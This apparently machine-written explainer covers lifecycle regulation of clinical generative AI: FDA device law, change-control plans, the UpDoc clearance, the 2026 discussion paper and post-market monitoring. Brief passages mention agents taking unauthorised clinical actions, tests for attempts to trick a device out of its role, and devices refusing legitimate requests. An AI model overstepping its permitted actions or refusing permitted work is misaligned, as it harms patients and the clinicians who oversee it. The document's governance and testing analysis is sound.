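# Lifecycle governance of clinical generative AI: safety review, privacy audits and the rules for models that change

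## Clinical generative AI and the points where it can be checked

A generative model is a computer model that produces new text, images or other content; a large language model (LLM) is the kind that produces text. Hospitals and software companies build clinical tools on such models. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, described current and possible uses in *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a paper for its advisory committee on digital health. These uses include writing up consultations, requesting approval from insurers, simulating patients for trainee doctors and suggesting diagnoses. Only some of these tools are legally medical devices.

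Governance of clinical generative AI means the rules, checks and named responsibilities that determine whether a tool goes into use and stays in use. A "lifecycle" approach spreads the checks from the first plan to the tool's retirement, whereas older practice relied mainly on an inspection before launch. Where the checks can go depends on the tool's parts and who controls each one.

### The parts of a system

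In a fictional example, a hospital wants help with discharge summaries, which tell a patient's own doctor what happened during a hospital stay and what should happen next. The hospital takes an LLM from an outside supplier, trains it further on the hospital's past notes, connects it to the electronic patient record and adds a button to the ward's screens. When a doctor presses the button, a draft summary appears, which the doctor corrects and signs. The whole arrangement, as doctors and patients encounter it, is a clinical generative AI system, and the supplier's model is one part of it.

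That model is a foundation model, a large general-purpose model on which other organisations build products. The FDA noted that developers typically do not make foundation models for one product or intend them as medical devices, and a different company usually adapts the model for a clinical task. The adapting company may learn little about the model's design or training data. Even the developers typically cannot know everything in such large data sets. Training produces the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour.

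Adaptation fits the general model to the clinical task. The simplest method is to write instructions (prompts) that accompany every request, telling the model to use certain headings, list each medicine the ward started or stopped, and add no diagnosis that is missing from the notes. Staff can include a few good summaries as examples. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights by continuing its training on a smaller, specific data set, in this case the hospital's old notes. Fine-tuning does not always improve performance. *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering* (2026) reports that a medically fine-tuned model scored no better than the general model it was built from.

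Neither method gives the model any information about the patient who is going home today. Retrieval software supplies it by fetching documents from the patient's record and passing them to the model as context. If the search misses yesterday's kidney result, even the best model will still produce a summary without it.

In the simplest design, ordinary code fixes the order of work, such as fetching five specified documents and then drafting. In an agent, the model itself plans the steps. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a system that takes a high-level goal, splits it into sub-tasks, acts through tools, observes the results and revises its plan, while people check it far less often than it acts. An agent version of the discharge assistant might find no result for a blood culture, search the laboratory system for one, and queue a follow-up test,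 so an error that would otherwise have affected only the draft could lead to a wrong order.

The system also includes more conventional software, such as guardrails (filters that block certain requests or answers), the code that passes data between the parts, and the interface. The interface determines whether a doctor sees the source of each statement before signing.

### What sets it apart from older medical software

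Most earlier AI devices, such as programs that mark suspected tumours on a scan, take one kind of input and choose among outcomes their makers set in advance. Users of a generative tool can often type anything. Evaluators have traditionally tested software on a representative sample of inputs and outputs. For generative devices, the range "may be too large for such testing to be practical", according to the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*).

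Open-ended output also blurs what a product is for. This matters legally because intended use, the purpose the maker states, largely decides whether device rules apply. In 2024 the FDA gave the example of an app that looks up known interactions between a herb and a drug, a low-risk product against which the agency generally does not enforce device rules. A generative version with the same stated purpose might invent an interaction or recommend a different combination, which is treatment advice. Summaries have the same weakness. According to Armoundas and Singh (2026), in *Total product lifecycle regulatory considerations and recommendations for generative AI-enabled medical devices*, a tool that summarises information for a person who can verify it is typically not a device, whereas one that produces recommendations for a particular patient typically is. A summarising tool that adds a diagnosis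 nobody raised to a discharge draft has moved into the second category, whatever its label.

A model can also give different outputs for the same input. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Order*, measured this in clinical orders. They gave two small open models 50 tasks in a simulated patient record and ran each task five times with every input fixed. At a setting that allows a fair amount of randomness in word choice, the larger model ordered something in 43 tasks, and in all 43 the set of orders differed between runs. In 26 the order appeared in some runs but not others, and in 28 a coded value, dose or type of test changed. The pass-or-fail score did not show this variation in 22 of the 43 tasks, because every run failed. Both models are weak (the larger passed 18% of its runs at that setting), so the rates are a poor guide to current commercial products.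 With randomness turned down almost to zero, orders still differed in 11 of 21 tasks, but no dose, drug or coded value changed.

Commercial models also vary from run to run, though the evidence here comes from document checks. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) tested how models check device documents against lists of requirements. No commercial service returned identical output for every prompt, and 12 of 14 changed at least one verdict. In one case, two runs on the same day cited the same document about a glucose meter but reached opposite conclusions on whether the study included enough measurements, while three other runs answered "cannot determine". The variation is often milder. In *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering*, the wording almost always changed between runs but the meaning stayed close. Still, a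 doctor who sees one draft cannot know what other drafts would have contained, and a test that runs each case once cannot measure this variation.

Under FDA guidance on off-the-shelf software, which the agency extended by analogy to foundation models, a device maker that uses such software gives up control over the software's life cycle but remains responsible for the device's safety and effectiveness. Suppliers announce some changes. OpenAI lists each of its models as active, deprecated or shut down and emails affected customers. One *Deprecation notice* set 23 July 2026 as the shutdown date for several models in its GPT-4o family, which gives hospitals a date to plan around.

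Updates are harder to spot when a model's name stays the same. In *Same Name, Moving Target*, Zhang (2026) criticises a review of mental-health tools for treating "GPT-4" as a single model when the name had covered a series of versions. Accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between the March and June 2023 versions, and answers to medical licensing questions also changed. In the *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark*, scores for Claude 3.5 also depended on which 2024 release the testers used.

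A newer version of a model is usually better on average, but it can get things wrong that the older version got right. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested models on judging whether a document answers a search query, a task outside medicine that resembles retrieval. Alibaba's Qwen 3.0 got wrong 22.6% of the judgements that Qwen 2.5 had got right. Reverting to the older version can also lose correct judgements. With one set of instructions, upgrading from Meta's Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of them, and reverting lost 21.8%. In *Assessment of LLMs on basic bioinformatics tasks requiring multi-step reasoning*, GPT-5.2 beat GPT-3.5 overall but did 50% worse on restriction mapping, the task of working out where enzymes cut DNA. So a model that its supplier announces as better may not be better at writing discharge summaries from a particular hospital's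 notes.

### Five points for a check

A hospital can check clinical generative AI at five points: task planning, data retrieval, model adaptation, release and use. At each point it can set up a gate, where work stops until specified evidence satisfies a named person or rule.

"Task planning" can mean people deciding what a tool is for before anyone builds it, or an agent choosing its next step while it is running. *FastOMOP* (2026) deals with the second kind, in a design for agents that analyse health records in a common research format. A planning agent decides which other agents to call and in what order, and fixed rules at the boundary with outside systems limit what any agent can do. *ClinGuard* (2026) splits the work between an agent that proposes steps and another that approves, revises or vetoes them. A committee can approve a tool's purpose in a meeting, but an agent makes new plans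 for each request, so those plans have to be checked by software or by a clinician when accepting or refusing an order.

The table applies the five points to the invented hospital, with a row for each meaning of task planning. Another hospital would assign some of the decisions to different people, and the maker of a commercial device would make several of them itself.

| Point | Question to settle | Evidence | Who decides | What reopens the decision |
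|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task planning, by people | What is the tool for, who will use it, and does the job need a generative model at all? | Written intended use; list of foreseeable errors and their harm; comparison with simpler software | Clinical lead and hospital committee | New patient group or users; drafts that start to recommend treatment |
| Task planning, by the agent | May the system take this step, with this tool, for this patient? | List of permitted actions; log of steps taken and blocked; repeated runs of the same case | Software rule for routine steps; clinician for any order | New tool or permission; new model version; an action nobody authorised |
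| Data retrieval | Did the right records for the right patient arrive, and nothing else? | Searches of charts with known contents; access logs; links from draft to source | Records lead for completeness; privacy officer for access | New search ranking, record software or note format |
| Model adaptation | Did new instructions or training improve the drafts without weakening safeguards or exposing patients? | Origin of the training notes and permission to use them; the same cases before and after; privacy tests | Technical owner and data-governance lead | New foundation model; new training notes; revised instructions |
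| Release | Is the finished system good enough for this ward? | Results against criteria fixed in advance; trial on local cases; regulator's authorisation where device law applies | Hospital committee | Change to any part, including guardrails and interface |
| Use | Does it still work, and do doctors still check the drafts? | Doctors' corrections; sampled reviews; error reports | Named owner with power to switch it off; signing doctor for each draft | Serious error; falling quality; supplier's notice; change in patients or practice |

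For a tool that changes, the last column matters most. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) gives a workable rule for it, which is to keep a frozen set of important cases and past failures and rerun it automatically whenever the supplier or model version, the prompts, the retrieval ranking or a large part of the document collection changes. Testers check the new outputs, which need not match the old text, for new factual errors, weaker refusals or more leakage of sensitive details, and then accept the update or roll it back. This rule catches only changes that somebody knows about. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, a review of AI in clinical chemistry, adds that laboratories should record the exact model version they validated. They should also distinguish supplier updates from local shifts, such as a new analyser or a different mix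 of patients, because the two may need different monitoring.

Checks on a clinical AI tool can require more evidence as more people rely on its output. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) describes this approach at Duke's health system in North Carolina, where staff can save reusable tasks for searching patient records. A clinician who keeps a task for personal use must review every output. Before the task is shared with roughly 6 to 20 colleagues, the team evaluates at least 30 runs and sends the results to Duke's innovation institute. Only two tasks had passed the final stage, approval for the whole health system.

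Agents also raise a problem of ownership, since a hospital can lose count of them. In *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare*, Prakash, Lind and Sisodia (2026) propose a register that gives each agent a named owner and a defined scope, and a retirement procedure that cancels its access rights. The register is sensible. They also report 56–63% fewer incidents than with no governance, but that figure is not evidence about hospitals, because it comes from a simulation in which they assumed every event probability and detection rate.

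### Why approval at launch is not enough

The FDA has long promoted a "total product lifecycle" approach, which follows a device from design into everyday use. Its cycle for AI has seven phases: planning and design, data collection and management, model building and tuning, testing, deployment, operation and monitoring, and evaluation of real-world performance. Oversight continues after launch because reviewers cannot try every input beforehand, and a maker who builds on somebody else's model may be unable to describe that model fully. Post-market monitoring, the collection of safety and performance data after a product goes into use, is meant to reduce the uncertainty that remains.

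The data phase of that cycle covers data for training and testing, but the cycle has no separate phase for the records a system fetches while in use. The four-stage hospital lifecycle in *Surfacing best practices for AI software development and integration in healthcare*, which runs from problem definition and procurement to lifecycle management, has none either. This is a gap for the discharge assistant, because a change in the hospital's record software can make its drafts worse even if the model has not changed.

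Existing quality rules also fit generative devices poorly. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, explains that US rules require fresh verification when a maker changes a device's design, but a generative device's performance can drift over time without any single identifiable modification. The FDA's August 2026 paper, which the agency describes as neither draft nor final guidance, contains a possible remedy. According to the law firm Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a maker could test the finished device before launch to set a baseline, then repeat the tests after a change to the model, prompts, retrieval or guardrails. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that the agency wants to know which contracts and technical controls would let makers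 detect a supplier's update. A predetermined change control plan, under which the FDA authorises listed changes in advance, could cover some updates, but only foreseeable ones.

The agency also asked whether stronger monitoring could justify accepting more uncertainty at launch. Lenz is sceptical because FDA guidance already allows this for other devices but, in Lenz's experience, the agency has been reluctant to do it.

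Armoundas and Singh turned the lifecycle idea into checklists for evaluation before launch, for changes and for monitoring. They want a plan for changes in how people use a tool, separate from the plan for the product, because use drifts too, for instance when people use a tool for purposes outside its label. They also want closer monitoring wherever performance varies more. The checklists include no thresholds. They recommend fine-tuning at each site for the highest accuracy, although the FDA had warned that site-specific versions make monitoring more complex. A hospital can measure its own assistant's errors on its own cases without seeing any of the supplier's data, so Armoundas and Singh overstate the problem when they write that nobody can assess foundation models for error or drift while the training data remain unknown.

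Solaiman (2025), in *From Bench to Bedside*, objects to the existing schemes on different grounds, arguing that they concentrate on products and technical risk and hardly consider the patient. Solaiman's "true lifecycle approach" has three phases (research and development, market approval, and use in practice) and builds the protections of medical law, such as informed consent and confidentiality, into each of them, with a route to redress when something goes wrong. It also covers administrative tools that fall outside device law, which could easily include a discharge assistant. The examples come mainly from Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, where Solaiman found separate parts of the scheme and proposes to join them. The approach remains a proposal, and Solaiman acknowledges that others may reject it. The order of the phases also fits poorly with local fine-tuning, since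 a hospital that trains a model on its own notes is doing development after the approval stage.

All of these schemes need someone to do the monitoring. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that it is still unclear whose job it is to ensure that performance does not degrade. She thinks vendors should do this, though in her experience they do not always, and that hospitals should vet the tools and use them responsibly.

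### The evidence an audit can rest on

An audit checks a system or its records against stated criteria, and an auditor of the discharge assistant could use several kinds of evidence. Legal texts set out the duties of the hospital and its supplier under device law and health-data laws, such as HIPAA in the United States and the GDPR in Europe. Reviews of plans and policies, along with staff surveys, help show whether anyone has taken on those duties. In controlled tests, researchers try out a single safeguard, such as a rule that blocks an agent's step, under conditions they control. In privacy experiments, they attack a fine-tuned model to find out whether it reveals details of the patients in its training notes. Tests before release measure the finished system's performance on chosen cases. One form is shadow deployment, which runs the system on live cases but hides its drafts from the ward.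 Trials and monitoring records show what happened once staff relied on a tool. Incident reports, recalls and enforcement cases document failures that someone noticed and reported.

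## United States device law and models that change

US device law applies to a clinical generative AI system only if the system, or one of its functions, meets the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA says it regulates devices, not generative AI as such. The fictional hospital's discharge assistant could therefore never be subject to device law, or could become subject to it because of one added feature.

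### When software is a device

Under section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, software is a device if its maker intends it for the diagnosis, cure, mitigation, treatment or prevention of disease. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2025), a Washington think tank, notes that the FDA does not typically regulate AI for administrative work such as scheduling and billing. A tool that only transcribes clinical notes would probably also fall outside FDA oversight, but that could change if it generated diagnostic suggestions too. Hall Render advises companies to consider what outputs a tool realistically produces and whether it directs or takes action, as well as its stated purpose.

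Congress narrowed the definition in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which excludes some clinical decision support, meaning software that helps a professional decide on care. The software has to meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, laboratory test signals or patterns such as a heart trace.
- It displays or analyses medical information, for instance a patient's record or a guideline.
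- It supports a health professional, or gives that professional recommendations, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that nobody has to rely mainly on the software.

A chatbot that gives treatment advice to patients cannot use the exclusion, because its user is not a professional. For hospital tools, the hardest condition to meet is independent review. If the discharge assistant suggests stopping a blood thinner, the doctor can check the basis when it links to the kidney result and the relevant paragraph of a guideline. A fluent explanation alone is not enough, because it is also generated text and may have little to do with how the model arrived at the suggestion.

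The FDA revised its guidance on the exclusion in January 2026. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency considers, among other things, whether software supports a professional's judgment or replaces and directs it. In 2022 the FDA treated a single specific recommendation as a sign that software was directing the professional. It now does not intend to enforce device rules against software that makes a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met.

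On this reading, most documentation tools stay outside device law. Hall Render lists clinical documentation, care coordination and patient outreach among the uses of agents that may fall outside the FDA's jurisdiction. But a tool's regulatory status can change during use. Arnold & Porter points to conversational tools that begin with general information and become more directive as the exchange goes on.

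Manufacturers make the first decision about whether their products fall under device law. In 2024 Dexcom, a diabetes technology company, added a generative feature to its over-the-counter glucose sensors that gives users personalised wellness recommendations. The company said the feature needed no FDA submission, MedTech Dive reported. A product's absence from the FDA's lists therefore shows only that it has not been through review. No federal device reviewer examines a tool outside device law before release or after an update, so hospitals have to review it themselves at both stages.

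### Clearance and the rule on changes

US law puts medical devices in Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate risk) or Class III (high risk). The maker of a Class II device usually files a premarket notification, known as a 510(k), to show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise new questions of safety or effectiveness. Because a 510(k) relies on this comparison, the FDA can clear a device that has little or no clinical evidence of its own. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can instead go through De Novo classification. Class III devices generally need premarket approval, which requires the maker to prove safety and effectiveness directly.

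Clearance covers the device as the maker described it. In a clearance letter, the FDA (2025) said that a later change needs a new 510(k) if it is a major change in the intended use, or if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, for example through a change in design, materials or manufacturing. The maker reviews, approves and records all other changes, and the FDA may see those records only at an inspection. The maker is therefore the first to judge whether a new model version "could significantly affect" safety.

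A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) allows part of that judgment to be made in advance. In the plan, the maker lists the expected changes, describes how it will test each one and what results would be acceptable, and assesses the risks. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. Under section 515C of the Act, a change that follows the authorised plan needs no new 510(k). If the maker departs from the plan, the ordinary test applies again, and failing to file when required violates the law on adulterated and misbranded devices. The FDA accepted the first such plans as early as 2020, according to Covington, several years before Congress gave it explicit authority.

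### UpDoc, a cleared device with a conversational agent

The FDA cleared UpDoc (file number K253281), prescription software that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin, on 23 December 2025, less than three months after receiving the application. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes a web portal for clinicians, a phone app for patients, and a cloud application made up of a Conversation Service (the "UpDoc Agent") and a Clinical Service.

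The clinician first enters the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose target and the rule for adjusting the dose. For example, the plan might be ten units of long-acting insulin each evening, plus two units every three days while the average morning glucose stays above target. The patient tells the agent the morning's reading by voice or chat, along with any missed doses, meals and symptoms. The Clinical Service applies the clinician's rule to those numbers and calculates a new dose of twelve units. The same numbers always produce the same answer. The agent then gives the patient the instruction. No single adjustment can exceed 20% unless the clinician decides otherwise. The system does not interpret symptoms, so if a patient reports one that the plan does not mention, it locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

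*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps device makers through FDA review, describes the design as "conversation on the outside and a deterministic protocol on the inside". This limits what a language model can get wrong but does not remove the risk. If the agent records 118 when the patient said 180, the Clinical Service will correctly apply its rules to the wrong number.

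The public file contains little evidence on that point. The decision summary marks both clinical studies and non-clinical performance "not applicable". The FDA relied on software documentation, cybersecurity material and usability studies in which representative patients and clinicians could perform the critical tasks safely. There is no published figure for how often the agent mishears a number. The predicate was d-Nav, an insulin calculator that patients use by typing on a keypad, so the comparison is closest for the dosing and weakest for the new part, the conversation.

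UpDoc's PCCP allows certain categories of change without a new 510(k). The FDA's decision summary gives the number of categories as six but lists five, and the company's own summary also lists five.

| Category | Examples | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Default values and definitions | Target range for fasting glucose; number of readings in an average; maximum configurable dose | Clinical decision logic stays the same |
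| Insulin products | Newly approved insulins; dosing ranges from updated guidelines | Only products and their settings change |
| Dosing features | Carbohydrate counting; sliding scales | New options stay within the cleared dosing logic |
| Interface | Spanish or Mandarin; new dashboards and colours | Safety-critical steps stay the same |
| Data entry | Apple HealthKit; new glucose monitors; extra input modes such as voice commands | Same types and quality of data |

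Every update must pass all the automated tests, and dosing must remain deterministic. Data from a new source must match manual entries exactly, with no errors in unit conversion.

No category covers replacing the model behind the conversation. The examples of new ways to enter data are all new channels for existing readings, though UpDoc could perhaps argue that a new speech model also qualifies. The language category is also ambiguous because it mentions instructions and app screens in Mandarin but not conversation. According to its summary, UpDoc will assess whether any change outside the plan needs a new submission. If its model supplier retires a version, UpDoc would therefore be the first to decide, under the general rule on changes, whether the replacement needs one.

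Some press reports in 2026 stated that no regulated generative device was on the US market, although UpDoc had held clearance for months. Part of the explanation is that neither of the FDA's documents on UpDoc uses the words "generative" or "language model", so a search for those terms would miss it. In these reports, "generative device" also tends to mean one whose generative model does the clinical work, and UpDoc's model only collects data and relays instructions. *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (Giese, 2026) treats Unpacked, a telephone therapy service from the company Limbic, as the first generative device doing substantial clinical work in the US. Unpacked is on the market, but the FDA has not authorised it.

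### The risk grid in the August 2026 discussion paper

The FDA's discussion paper of 18 August 2026 contains the agency's fullest thinking on devices that do more than UpDoc. It has 30 pages and 26 questions, and is neither guidance nor policy. The FDA states that the paper sets no expectations for evidence in future applications and leaves open whether existing law would permit the ideas in it. Covington thinks formal policy could be months or years away. For AI devices in general, the agency published a discussion paper in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance came years later.

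The paper starts with a grid for judging the risk of each function on two axes. Risk rises along the first axis as the function goes from giving non-directive information, to directing an action, to taking an action under a professional's supervision, to acting alone. It rises along the second as the consequences of relying on a wrong output go from limited to severe.

Innolitics reports the FDA's examples. Advice to put hydrocortisone cream on poison ivy is low on the grid. Advice on whether to go to an emergency department with chest pain, or on how to adjust long-acting insulin, is high, even though the software only provides information in both cases. Among systems that act on their own, one that prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat carries less risk than one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

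In the FDA's view, an output can become more directive as it becomes more specific and personal, even if it avoids words like "should", and adding "talk to your doctor" does not necessarily make it less directive. Hall Render adds that, for tools deciding whether a patient needs urgent care, the agency counts both missed urgent cases and unnecessary referrals as errors, because sending everyone to hospital also does harm. The same output may be riskier for a patient than for a doctor, and for a generalist than for a specialist. Functions that measure something can also be risky even if they give no advice, since a user may be unable to check the number.

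Lenz points out that the grid resembles ISO 14971, the standard for risk management in devices, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because less supervision makes an error more likely to reach a patient but does not show how often the model errs. Covington notes that the grid does not show whether a function is a device, how it relates to Classes I to III, or how much evidence each region would require. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, reads those omissions as deliberate. Developers can use the grid to argue about risk but cannot yet use it to plan a submission.

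### Testing a device the way medicine tests doctors

The FDA's main idea for review before launch is a competency assessment, modelled on how medicine assesses trainee doctors. Reviewers cannot test a device with open-ended inputs on every case it might meet. Medicine has the same problem with trainees, so it tests their core abilities, watches them in practice and checks them again later. According to Innolitics, the agency drew on work by Patel and Blumenthal (2026) in *JAMA Health Forum*, a licensure scheme by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel (2026) in *JAMA*, and an article by Freyer and colleagues (2025) in *Nature Medicine*. In the FDA's account, quoted by Eglovitch, two recent studies found generative AI "too broad, adaptive, and opaque" for the present device framework and proposed licensing examinations, supervised practice and public reporting instead.

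The FDA wants any tests to cover the finished device as people will use it, not just the foundation model. A high score for the supplier's model does not show how it behaves with a device maker's prompts, retrieval, guardrails and screens.

The assessment would begin with benchmarking, here meaning large-scale testing outside patient care with well-defined, reusable tests. Innolitics sets out ten elements, and a maker would choose those that fit the device's use and risk.

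| Group | Element | What the tests would probe |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising danger and escalating | Time taken to spot an emergency as a case develops; false reassurance; too few or too many referrals |
| Safety | Staying within scope | Attempts to trick the device out of its role; drift in long conversations; refusal of legitimate requests |
| Safety | Calibration and deferral | False confidence on disputed or outdated points |
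| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge and accuracy | Current guidelines, contraindications, drug interactions, special populations |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering and analysing information | Follow-up questions; missing diagnoses; settling too early on one answer |
| Clinical proficiency | Numbers and measurement | Doses by weight or kidney function; unit conversions; implausible values |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Clarity for different readers; empathy; coercive wording; users' tendency to trust too much |
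| Generalisability | Robustness and reproducibility | Repeated runs; rephrased questions; a different order of inputs; long conversations |
| Generalisability | Subgroup performance | Demographic groups, dialects, accents, literacy levels |
| Agents only | Agentic skills | Safe planning; noticing a tool's errors; stopping for a person before an irreversible action |

Makers would fix the methods and pass marks in advance. The experts who grade the answers would be independent of both the device maker and the model's developer, and the FDA would hold an LLM judge, a language model that grades another system's outputs, to the same standard. The agency also recognises that questions in public benchmarks may have appeared in a foundation model's training data, that scores may already be near the maximum, and that the cases may not resemble real patients. One possible solution is for independent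 organisations to keep test sets secret.

The comparison with doctors is a good argument for testing a sample of abilities rather than a sample of the endless range of inputs, but it is a weaker guide to what a pass means. Human abilities tend to go together, so an examiner can reasonably assume that a doctor who manages difficult cases will manage simple ones. Models' abilities are more uneven. GPT-5.2, for example, did worse than the much older GPT-3.5 on one narrow task. A supplier's update can also change a model after it has passed. Repeated runs and retests after changes, both part of the FDA's scheme, therefore matter more for a model than for a person.

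Lenz doubts that the new vocabulary adds much, because benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially verification and validation, which device makers already do. Lenz's stronger objection is that the FDA did not discuss how to write design requirements for a product whose outputs vary, even though pass marks are supposed to follow from those requirements.

Good benchmark results may not carry over to a clinic, so the FDA would add clinical confirmation. It describes five forms, in rising order of rigour and exposure of patients:

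1. Retrospective evaluation runs the device on real inputs from past patients.
2. Shadow deployment runs it on live cases with its outputs hidden.
3. In standardised patient interactions, trained actors play set cases.
4. In clinician adjudication, qualified clinicians judge the device's outputs on real cases.
5. A prospective clinical study follows actual use and may be a randomised trial.

The FDA emphasises that not every device would need a prospective study. It has not decided how large the studies should be or what benchmark they should use, such as the consensus of a panel of clinicians or the performance of a typical clinician in practice. Wilson Sonsini notes two further questions in the paper: whether studies should sometimes assess the doctor and device together, and whether the fair comparison is the care a patient would otherwise receive, which may be a long wait or nothing.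 The choice of comparison could decide the result, because a tool that does worse than a specialist might still be better for a patient than a three-month wait.

The order of the five also suits some devices better than others. Giese argues that retrospective and shadow testing do not work for a conversational device, because its replies change what the patient says next, and a stored conversation does not show how the patient would have responded to a different reply. Limbic instead had volunteers hold live sessions with its system, a language model on its own or a human therapist, and blinded clinicians rated the transcripts. The discharge assistant does not have this problem, since a draft summary does not change the notes it is based on.

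### Monitoring, suppliers' updates and agents

The most important question in the paper may be whether to accept more uncertainty at launch in exchange for monitoring afterward. Wilson Sonsini describes three monitoring methods. The maker could rerun the benchmarks on a schedule and after events such as a model change, independent clinicians could review samples of real inputs and outputs, and the maker could watch for drift in patients, data or model components against thresholds it set in advance. The FDA also asked whether supervisory software agents could do some of this monitoring, and how to evaluate them.

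Innolitics argues strongly for exchanging premarket evidence for monitoring. It says that a premarket study captures one model version and one group of patients at one moment, costs money before the product earns any, and can bankrupt a small company, while monitoring catches failures that nobody predicted. The consultancy sells services to device makers and has campaigned for this change since 2024, but it is right that a study captures only one moment. Its argument is weaker on who bears the remaining risk, because a premarket study can expose an error before the device reaches ordinary patients, while monitoring usually finds it afterwards. The exchange looks most defensible where errors show quickly and can be reversed, so it would suit advice on a rash better than advice on a stroke.

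Monitoring also has to be enforced. Giese reports that the FDA has already made it a condition for a few recent De Novo devices, but finds it unclear how the agency will enforce this in practice.

Existing law is hardest to apply when a supplier changes its foundation model, because the device can then change without any action by its maker. Arnold & Porter reports that the FDA is considering responses ranging from a note in the maker's own quality records to authorisation before the change takes effect. PCCPs fall between these, but they suit only foreseeable changes, and nobody outside the supplier knows what the next version will do. In a published 2024 submission to the FDA, Innolitics proposed rerunning a fixed test every night to catch a cloud supplier that changes its model without notice. The test would detect a shift in whatever it measures but could miss one elsewhere.

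The company Limbic tested its therapy system with four foundation models (GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Llama 3). The bare models varied in quality, but the results converged once Limbic's own software layer constrained each one. Giese suggests that such a study could support a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) for swapping models. The design is good for showing that a device tolerates a range of models, but a future version could still behave unlike any of the four, so the plan would also need a retest for each swap.

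The FDA also suggested a voluntary Foundation Model Device Master File. A model's developer would send the agency confidential information, which a device maker could refer to with the developer's permission but could not see. The file could cover the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, known failures, results for different groups of patients, guardrails, audit logs and commitments to announce updates. It would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to provide evidence for its own product. The scheme could save several makers from each having to document the same model. It is doubtful that developers would take part, and the FDA itself asked what would make the files useful when developers have "limited incentive to disclose". Hospitals would gain little directly, since the contents would go to FDA reviewers and not to customers.

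The FDA has proposed no separate framework for AI agents. Some agents will not be devices. An agent that controls another medical device or takes a clinically significant action may be one, and the agency wants to know how its autonomy, its tools and the length of its chain of actions should affect the pass marks. If the discharge assistant only searched for a missing blood culture, it might remain an administrative tool. If it could place the follow-up order itself, the case for treating that function as a device would be much stronger.

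### What the commenters want

The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, counts more than 500 comments with widely varying advice. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) lists patients, providers and device firms among the commenters.

The sharpest dispute is over who should be responsible for the safety and performance of generative devices. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want the FDA to hold technology companies responsible, arguing that the makers are best placed to evaluate the devices. The FDA had left the question open, asking how to divide monitoring among makers, clinicians, hospitals and professional bodies. The providers are right that a doctor on a ward cannot test a model,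 but a maker cannot monitor a device alone either, because the hospital holds the records of doctors' corrections and the later course of the patient's illness. If a rule put the duty on makers, hospitals would still need to give them that data.

In a comment to the FDA before the paper appeared, the American Hospital Association argued that gaps remain in monitoring devices once they are in use, and that AI, especially generative AI, keeps changing, according to the trade magazine 24x7. The American Medical Association had also already called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation, but that position leaves most of the hard choices open.

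Industry accepts the grid's outline but wants to limit its reach. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) calls the two axes a meaningful advance and asks the FDA to refine them. The Chamber also insists that "device" should not include software outside the statutory definition, and it warns that a framework that is too strict or too loose could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. The federation's members include device makers, foundation model developers and health systems, whose interests on liability are likely to differ.

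The open question among lawyers and regulatory specialists is whether the FDA has the authority to carry out the proposals. Lenz thinks the proposals for testing before launch fit within existing processes but the monitoring proposals may need new powers. If the FDA accepted weaker evidence at launch in exchange for monitoring, and then lacked the power to compel that monitoring, it would have given up one safeguard without securing the other. No draft guidance appears to have followed the comments by early December 2026.

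### The TEMPO pilot

The FDA is asking whether to accept more uncertainty, and it is already doing so on a small scale. It announced the Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) pilot in December 2025 and began taking statements of interest on 2 January 2026. The pilot works alongside ACCESS, a Medicare payment model for technology-supported care of chronic conditions. A participating maker may ask the FDA to use enforcement discretion, which means choosing not to enforce certain requirements, including authorisation before marketing. In return, the maker collects and shares real-world data on how the device performs.

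Press reports in September 2026 were therefore correct that the pilot lets some generative devices reach patients before authorisation. According to an FDA training transcript, this applies only to care under ACCESS and to devices without potential for serious risk to patients' health, safety or welfare. The FDA plans to choose up to about ten makers in each of four clinical areas.

The pilot's four participants by August 2026 were Dexcom, Cadence, SonderMind and Limbic. Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot* identifies Cadence and Limbic as users of generative AI, and Giese adds Dexcom, whose programme includes generative insights.

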